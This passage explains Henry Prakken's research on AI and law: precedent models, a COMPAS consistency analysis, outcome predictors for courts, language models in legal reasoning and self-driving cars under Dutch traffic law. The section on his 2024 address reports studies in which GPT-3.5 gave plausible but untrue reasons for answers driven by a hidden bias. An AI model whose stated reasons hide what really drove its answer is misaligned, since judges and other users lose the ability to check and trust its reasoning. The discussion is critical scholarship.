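Horty's model goes straight from the factors to the outcome, whereas lawyers usually reason through intermediate concepts. They might first conclude from a false name and a missing address that a seller hid his identity, and then that he committed fraud. In *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (2023), Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues therefore let precedents bind at each step.

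Trevor Bench-Capon objected in a 2023 note and a longer 2024 article that such models can give the wrong outcome. His example is about two children who want ice cream. Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and his mother let him have some. Emma made her bed but interrupted her teacher. If Max's case means that good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school, Emma must get ice cream too. But her father might reasonably think that interrupting a teacher is worse than not paying attention, even though both are bad behaviour at school.

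In *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) replied that the simple model does not always force this result. If the parents record only what Emma did, Max's case does not bind them, because she did not fold her clothes. It can bind them if they also record an intermediate conclusion, such as "Emma tidied her room".

They agreed, however, that the simple model cannot express how strongly a conclusion holds. To express this, they replaced the intermediate factors with dimensions, which are scales instead of yes-or-no features. Emma may then score higher than Max for behaviour at home, but interrupting the teacher counts as worse behaviour at school than Max's inattention, so her parents are free to refuse her ice cream. If she had only been inattentive too, they would have to follow Max's case and give her ice cream.

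Bench-Capon had written that factors with different strengths lead to dimensions, but preferred to convert the dimensions back into factors. Prakken and van Woerkom answered that this requires a cut-off point on each scale, which can be hard to identify. They also pointed out that basic factors vary in strength (a child can be more or less inattentive), so the objection applies equally to the model without intermediate steps that Bench-Capon took as his standard.

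The reply answers the ice cream example, but it uses a richer model that requires someone to decide where each child's behaviour belongs on the scale. Bench-Capon also objected that intermediate factors are not part of the law in common-law systems. Prakken and van Woerkom said they were not competent to judge this, and defended their model for any legal system in which such concepts matter.

### Testing the COMPAS data

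Researchers can use the same idea to check a computer program's decisions by treating its past outputs as precedents. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi, Prakken and Verheij (2024) did this for COMPAS, an American program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the program's scores for about 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and accused it of racial discrimination. Van Woerkom and his co-authors say the consensus is that ProPublica's analysis was flawed, but researchers still use the data.

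They asked whether the scores were consistent. In one of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence has a risk score of 5, and a 20-year-old man with four has a score of 8. Being younger, being male and having more prior offences all point to a higher risk, so a 25-year-old woman with two prior offences should score between 5 and 8, and a score of 4 would be inconsistent.

The first test covered 11,671 rows and used age, age at first arrest, sex, prior offences and partnership status as inputs. When the researchers chose the direction of each input themselves, between 0% and 7% of the risk scores were consistent, depending on the type of score and how finely it was divided. They did not conclude that COMPAS was arbitrary, because the program also uses information that ProPublica never received, such as drug problems, and defendants who look inconsistent may have differed on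 that information. This explanation is likely but untested, since checking it would require the missing data. The measure is also strict, because one oddly scored defendant can make many others inconsistent.

For the second test they used about 12,000 rows and looked at the level of supervision that COMPAS recommends, from 1 to 4. This depends mainly on the program's own risk scores, which are in the data. With the raw risk scores as inputs, 84% of the recommendations were consistent. With decile scores, which rank people from 1 to 10 against a reference group, the figure was 100%. (It fell to 22% when a linear regression chose the direction of the inputs, so the result depends on getting the directions right.)

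The rise from 84% to 100% was suspicious because converting raw scores to deciles should preserve their order, and so should never make the recommendations more consistent. The researchers found one man with a raw score of 0.14 for general reoffending in decile 7 and another with 0.11 in decile 8. In a third test, only 23% of the conversions for general reoffending and 47% of those for failure to appear in court were consistent. All the conversions for violent reoffending were consistent with each other, but not with the cut-off points in the developer's manual.

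The cause is unknown. Someone may have entered the scores wrongly or swapped them between people, or the developers may have used several conversion scales. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had noticed the problem before, although many studies rely on the decile scores. The method revealed a real fault in the dataset, but it did not establish whether COMPAS itself treats defendants consistently.

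### Justifying a prediction by precedent

Prakken and Rosa Ratsma also developed a method that uses precedents to justify individual predictions made by a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Two imaginary players argue about the prediction. The proponent defends it by citing the most similar past case with the same outcome. The opponent can cite a case that went the other way or point out that the new case is weaker in some respect. The proponent may then reply that another difference compensates for the weakness.

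In *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2025) added reasons for these replies. In their example, a classifier labels an attack with ten casualties as terrorism, and the proponent cites a terrorist attack with five. The opponent objects that the new attack involved a more sophisticated weapon, which suggests an assassination. The proponent answers that the higher number of casualties compensates for this, under an expert's rule that applies at four or more casualties. An expert can add an exception for extremely sophisticated weapons, and an exception to that exception for attacks with at least 30 casualties.

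Experts may not have such rules ready, so Peters and his co-authors tried to derive them from data. They trained a classifier on incidents after 1997 in the Global Terrorism Database to predict whether an attack was a suicide attack. It was right in 98% of cases. A second program found 56 stable decision rules in the data, and the researchers calculated which features most influenced the classifier's predictions in the cases each rule covered.

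Even after the researchers limited the search, the method produced 115,192 possible comparisons between features, far more than anyone could check. They concluded that experts could realistically inspect the decision rules and the strongest comparisons, but not every comparison. The experiment measured how many comparisons the method generated and how many features each involved, but did not test whether the justifications helped anyone judge a prediction.

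A justification of this kind also does not show how the classifier reached its output. The original method works without access to the classifier. The 2025 version uses the classifier to calculate which features matter, but it averages over groups of cases and does not trace an individual prediction. The proponent can also always win, because the rules allow an empty reply when nothing compensates for a weakness. Peters and his co-authors call this "somewhat unsatisfactory but necessary". The method could therefore also have justified the opposite prediction.

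A user can still learn from the argument which precedents support the prediction and which differences have to be explained away. An empty reply warns the user that the prediction is hard to defend. But if the classifier relied on something improper, the justification may not reveal it. Peters and his co-authors mention at the end of their paper that, without the empty reply, the precedents could be used to classify the cases directly, and that the reasons given would then be the ones that produced the outcome.

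## His position on AI in court and on machines that must obey the law

Prakken entered the public debate about AI in the courts because of outcome predictors, programs that forecast how a court will decide. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that their program could correctly determine, in 79% of cases, whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of a particular article. The *Daily Telegraph* reported that the program weighed legal evidence and moral considerations. The Dutch newspaper *NRC* wrote that big data could replace the judge, and in September 2017 Frits Bakker, then president of the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, suggested automating decisions in routine cases.

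Prakken answered in a 2018 Dutch law journal article, which he later translated as *Is the Robot Judge Near?* (2020). According to Prakken, the Dutch justice minister cited the article in a letter to parliament.

### Predicting a decision and making one

The Strasbourg program counted words and phrases in judgments and related the counts to the outcomes. To "predict" a judgment it needed the Court's own summary of the facts and a substantial part of its reasoning, so the judges had to write most of the judgment first. The 79% is also less impressive than it sounds. A coin gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, and the Court found a violation in 84% of cases of this kind, so someone who always answered "violation" would have done better. (That person would never spot a case without a violation, though, while a program can, as Bex and Prakken conceded in *The legal prediction industry*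 (2020).)

Masha Medvedeva and colleagues later built a predictor that used only the facts and the history of the proceedings. It was right in 75% of cases. The three phrases that pointed most strongly to a violation were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant", none of which is a legal reason to find a violation. When the researchers trained it only on cases older than the ones it had to predict, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%.

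Prakken's main objection would hold even for a far more accurate program. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Judges do not forecast their decisions. They make them and have to justify them.
2. A justification needs legal grounds.
3. A statistical correlation is not a legal ground.
4. A prediction that rests only on correlations therefore gives a judge no reason to decide either way.

Bex and Prakken illustrate the third premise with a criminal judge who thinks it matters whether a defendant would lose his job by going to prison. Unemployment correlates with where people live, so a program trained on past sentences would link address to prison. But no judge could tell a man that he is going to prison because he lives in the Bronx, while his accomplice gets a suspended sentence because he lives on Manhattan's Upper East Side.

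Some supporters of outcome predictors compare them with programs that recognise skin cancer, which doctors should arguably consult if the programs outperform them. Bex and Prakken reply that the doctor and the cancer program do the same task, and that a microscope can show which of them was right. An outcome predictor is more like a program that forecasts what the doctor will say. If it forecasts a doctor's mistake, the forecast still counts as correct.

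The objection does not apply to every program. Bex and Prakken accept what they call algorithmic experts in court if the judge has enough insight into their quality. These programs estimate a fact that the judge would otherwise ask a human expert about, such as the risk of reoffending or the nitrogen emissions from a building project. Bex and Prakken are also more open to programs that predict from legally relevant factors, such as whether the parties to a trade secrets dispute signed a non-disclosure agreement. Such programs correctly predicted the outcomes of 82% to 88% of American trade secrets cases and could give reasons a lawyer would recognise. But people had to mark the factors by hand, which is already a form of legal interpretation.

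Even a crude program for predicting court decisions can be useful outside the courtroom. A company that often goes to court saves money if the program estimates its chances of winning slightly better than its staff do, and legal scholars can use such programs to look for improper influences on judges.

### What an accuracy figure tells a judge

In 2018 a Dutch judge said that judges would soon have to explain why they departed from an algorithm's prediction. This assumes that a good program's prediction is the normal decision, the one that most competent judges would take. Bex and Prakken (2021) argued in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* that this assumption is wrong.

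One measure of a program is its precision, the share of its predictions of an outcome that turn out to be right. This can be written Pr(X | "X"), the probability of decision X given that the program predicts X. Suppose a program predicts a win for the plaintiff in 100 test cases and is right in 85. It might have been right in all 70 clear cases but only 15 of the 30 hard ones. For a judge with a hard case, the relevant figure is then 50%. The judge has to study the case to find out whether it is hard, and can then ignore the prediction.

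In a keynote lecture in December 2024, *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, Prakken used an example to explain what philosophers call the reference class problem. If 98% of Italians eat pasta every week and Claudia is Italian, it seems 98% likely that she does too, until you learn that she is allergic to it. Likewise, judges always know more about a case than the information a program uses to predict the outcome.

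The argument shows that judges have extra information, but not that they use it well. Judges who study every detail might still make more mistakes than judges who follow the program. Giovanni Sartor put this point to Bex and Prakken, who took it up later in 2021 in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* A bank reasons this way when it lends money, because it cares about its losses over thousands of loans and can accept being unfair to a few customers. Bex and Prakken saw no objection in principle to judges following a program if research proved that this reduced errors and the legal system valued that more than justice in the individual case. But they thought that most legal procedures put individual justice first, and their case against predictors depends partly on this view of what courts are for. They also thought that building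 such a program might need major technical advances.

The best argument for giving judges a predictor is equality. People with similar cases should get similar outcomes whoever the judge is, which is why judges already look at what their colleagues decide. A shared predictor might show judges when they depart from the pattern, and perhaps expose a bias.

Bex and Prakken reply that the effect depends on how judges use the program. If all judges must follow it, the same case will always get the same outcome, but the mistakes in the old judgments will be repeated. The program's accuracy will rise to 100% only because judges obey it. If judges only consult it, they cannot learn from a bare prediction which earlier cases are similar. A program that works from text can miss a small difference in wording that matters greatly in law. Judges may also feel pressure to agree with the program, and they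 may think less hard.

This is a good answer to predictions without reasons. Whether judges would in practice be more consistent with a program than without one is a question for experiments, and Bex and Prakken complain that hardly anyone does them. Prakken's model is the older research on Tessec, a Dutch program for social assistance decisions. Researchers found errors in 34 of 50 cases before an office introduced it and in 18 of 50 afterwards. (A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it does measure whether the work improved.)

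He still held this view in his 2024 keynote, where he cited a survey by Medvedeva and Pauline McBride of 171 papers on programs that were said to predict judgments. In 159 of the papers, the program needed text from the decision it was supposed to predict, and reported accuracy was below 80% in the other 12.

In 2018 Prakken accepted fully automatic decisions in cases such as speeding, where a computer can establish the facts and nobody has to interpret them. For harder cases he wanted a "sparring partner" that would suggest arguments to a judge and point out weak spots. He thought argument models combined with language technology could soon provide one. When he took up his chair at Utrecht University in 2023, he told the university that AI could support judges but not replace them.

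### Language models and the 2024 inaugural address

ChatGPT changed the question, because a language model can produce legal grounds on request. Prakken had commented on the legal uses of language models at a meeting of Dutch lawyers in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. In his inaugural address in September 2024, he asked whether computers could now argue as well as a good lawyer, and gave three reasons to doubt it.

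The first was unreliable information. A language model generates the most probable next word, so it will probably complete "Johan Cruijff was born in" with "Amsterdam", because those words often occur together. The same process also produces plausible errors. In December 2022 ChatGPT described Prakken as professor of AI and law at Utrecht, nine months before he became one. In August 2024 he asked a newer version who had supervised his doctorate. It named Harm Koppelaar, whom he had never heard of, and Jaap van den Herik, a well-known figure in AI and law who had not supervised him. When Prakken asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT apologised and gave two new names, of people he doubts exist.

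Such errors had already reached the courts. An American lawyer had filed a pleading full of cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a Dutch judge had estimated the lifespan of solar panels partly with ChatGPT's help. Prakken cited tests in which GPT-3.5 invented legal information or sources in 69% of its answers, and a later experiment in which GPT-4 did so in 43%. Commercial legal research tools that combined a language model with a search engine still did so in 17% to 33% of their answers.

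His second reason was that a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions to which the right answer was always A. The model then tended to choose A even when B was right, and gave a reason related to the subject of the question. In other tests, the skin colour, gender or religion of people in a story influenced the answers, even about who had committed a crime. This is the same problem as that of the defendant from the Bronx, but harder to detect, because the written explanation may contain only proper legal grounds. A judge can still assess a written argument on its merits, whatever produced it, as Bex and Prakken had advised judges to do with a program's explanations. The danger is greatest when people trust the conclusion without checking the argument.

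The third reason was that nobody had a sound method for judging the quality of a model's legal arguments. GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam, and ChatGPT had passed four law school exams with low marks but failed the Brazilian and Portuguese bar exams. Prakken objected that an exam grade measures the quality of arguments only indirectly, because it also reflects knowledge of the law. The questions and answers may also have been in a model's training data, and companies keep changing their models, so others cannot repeat the tests.

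In his November 2024 Bologna lecture, *Generative AI and Law*, he discussed an experiment in which mock jurors found the case proven 88% of the time when a lawyer had written the complaint and 80% when ChatGPT had. He classed this too as an indirect test, because it measures how convincing a complaint is but not whether its reasoning is sound.

Experts can check the inner workings of a knowledge-based system, but they can only test a language model's output, which is in ordinary language and can be vague. Prakken wants researchers to combine ideas about good arguments from logic, linguistics and psychology into one practical evaluation method.

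He considers this legally relevant too, because the European Union's AI Act classifies AI that supports the administration of justice as high-risk and sets requirements for transparency and human control. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the requirements for high-risk systems were due to follow later. Prakken said it was not yet clear how these requirements would work in practice, but he expected a system's quality and reliability to be important.

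He advised using language models, for now, only for language tasks such as translating, summarising, finding information in documents and turning bullet points into a letter. He advised against using them for legal judgement where serious interests are at stake, certainly in court, until sound research shows that they are reliable enough.

The test results Prakken relied on come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and products of the same period, so the error rates do not describe the models of December 2026. His Bologna slides already included the remark that "2023 is ancient history". Evaluating the models is still a problem, however. In a project for 2026 and 2027, Cor Steging, a researcher at Utrecht supervised by Bex, is comparing the reasoning of current language models with legal standards and studying what it would need to be sound. The project description, AlgoSoc's *Correct Legal Reasoning in Artificial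 Intelligence*, calls the reasoning capabilities of many current AI systems "poorly understood".

### The hybrid approach

Prakken would instead keep a knowledge-based system for the legal argument and use a language model to communicate with it. The language model helps designers extract rules and other knowledge from legal texts when they build the system. Later, it translates a user's story into formal statements. The knowledge-based system builds and compares the arguments, and the language model puts the result into ordinary language. In the case of the late benefit application, the language model would record that the applicant's child was ill, and the knowledge-based system would use a logic such as ASPIC+ to work out what follows. The police fraud tool already works somewhat like this.

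The translation is the weak point, because if the language model records a fact wrongly, the core will reason correctly from a false premise. Prakken had explained in 2018 why this step is difficult. A program that handles fraud complaints has to recognise that a seller used "cunning tricks", which people can describe in many different ways. Language models had become much better at such work by 2024, but deciding that a story amounts to cunning tricks is already a legal judgement, and in a hybrid system the language model may make it. The advantage of a hybrid system is that a judge can see which facts and rules the core used, and correct them.

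Prakken accepts that hybrid systems will be smaller and less widely available than ChatGPT, and that purely generative systems may one day become reliable enough. In that case, he would use formal models of argument to write better instructions for them. By 2024, researchers had mostly instructed models to state a rule, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion, which leaves out most of what is difficult in law. Formal models could also help people check what a language model has written. Logic began as a way of analysing reasoning and became a way of automating it in the 1950s. In Bologna, Prakken suggested that it might now be returning to its first role.

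### Self-driving cars and Dutch traffic law

A judge can reject a computer's advice, but a self-driving car has to act on its own assessment of the law, often before anyone can intervene. In a 2016 position paper, *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, Prakken compared this task with those his field usually studies. The car doesn't have to argue against an opponent or resolve disputed evidence about the past, and most of the situations it meets are routine. Its decisions also need less justification, because a log file may be enough if something goes wrong.

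He examined the problem for Dutch law in 2017, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*. Traffic law is difficult to program even though it is short, fairly precise and seldom changes.

Some Dutch traffic rules are vague. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", and must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to do so reasonably. A general article forbids anyone to endanger or hinder traffic. Police in California once stopped a Google car that was driving at 24 miles an hour in a 35-mile-an-hour zone with a long queue behind it. Google had limited the car's speed for safety, but in the Netherlands the car would have broken the general article.

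Rules also conflict. A driver must not block a junction, but must stop there if a police officer says so. Dutch law settles this by ranking officers' instructions above signs and rules, but the Supreme Court had to settle another conflict, about who has to give way. Some exceptions are not in the traffic rules at all. Someone who carefully drives through a red light to get a wounded person to hospital may be acting lawfully under a general principle of criminal law.

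It is sometimes socially acceptable to break the law, for example by driving slightly too fast when the other cars in a line are doing the same. Prakken therefore calls the behaviour of machines that must obey the law "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed".

He compares three ways of designing a car that obeys the law:

- Engineers can build it so that it cannot break the rules, and verify this beforehand. That only works if they can foresee the situations it will meet.
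- They can give it a formal version of the law and let it reason about what to do. It can then handle exceptions and priorities, but it still has to recognise what counts as danger.
- They can train it on many examples and test the result. This gives no guarantee, and if the law is only implicit in the test scenarios, it is hard to check whether they leave something out.

Prakken concludes that all three need a formal version of traffic law, because whether an action is legal often depends on several rules at once. The rule on keeping right, for example, would become "if the car is on a public road and no exception applies, it must keep to the rightmost lane". Exceptions include a traffic jam on a motorway and a police officer's instruction. An engineer who wants the car to choose the fastest lane in a jam can then link that behaviour to the traffic jam exception.

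Logic can represent this structure well, but it can't determine whether a manoeuvre is dangerous. Prakken doubted that his field's models of precedent would help a car on the road, because most of them assume two opposing sides and because the Dutch judgments on traffic accidents are too varied to yield clear answers. Engineers could still use those judgments as test situations.

He proposed that government and industry, perhaps with insurers, agree on standards that translate the vague terms into specific behaviour. This resembles the seven-day rule for late benefit applications, which he criticised because the designers had settled a question that belonged to the judge. The car's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to drive in a way that is safely within the law, without working out the full meaning of "danger". A cautious standard can make that possible, as long as it does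 not hold up traffic.

His account of what self-driving cars could perceive is dated. It relied partly on a 2014 report that Google's car detected pedestrians as moving blurs of pixels and could not recognise a police officer waving at traffic to stop. Better sensors and software help with these problems, but someone still has to decide how much care the law requires.

Under Dutch law, the owner of a car that hits a cyclist or pedestrian almost always has to pay, even if the other person made a mistake, so drivers must expect mistakes. One court remarked that cyclists without lights are nothing unusual in Amsterdam. For this reason Prakken questioned researchers' attention to moral dilemmas, such as whether a car should kill a pedestrian or its own passenger. Such cases hardly ever come before Dutch courts. The closest he found involved a driver who swerved to avoid a roe deer at night and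 hit another car. He thought researchers should first work on cars that drive carefully enough to avoid these situations without slowing everyone else down.
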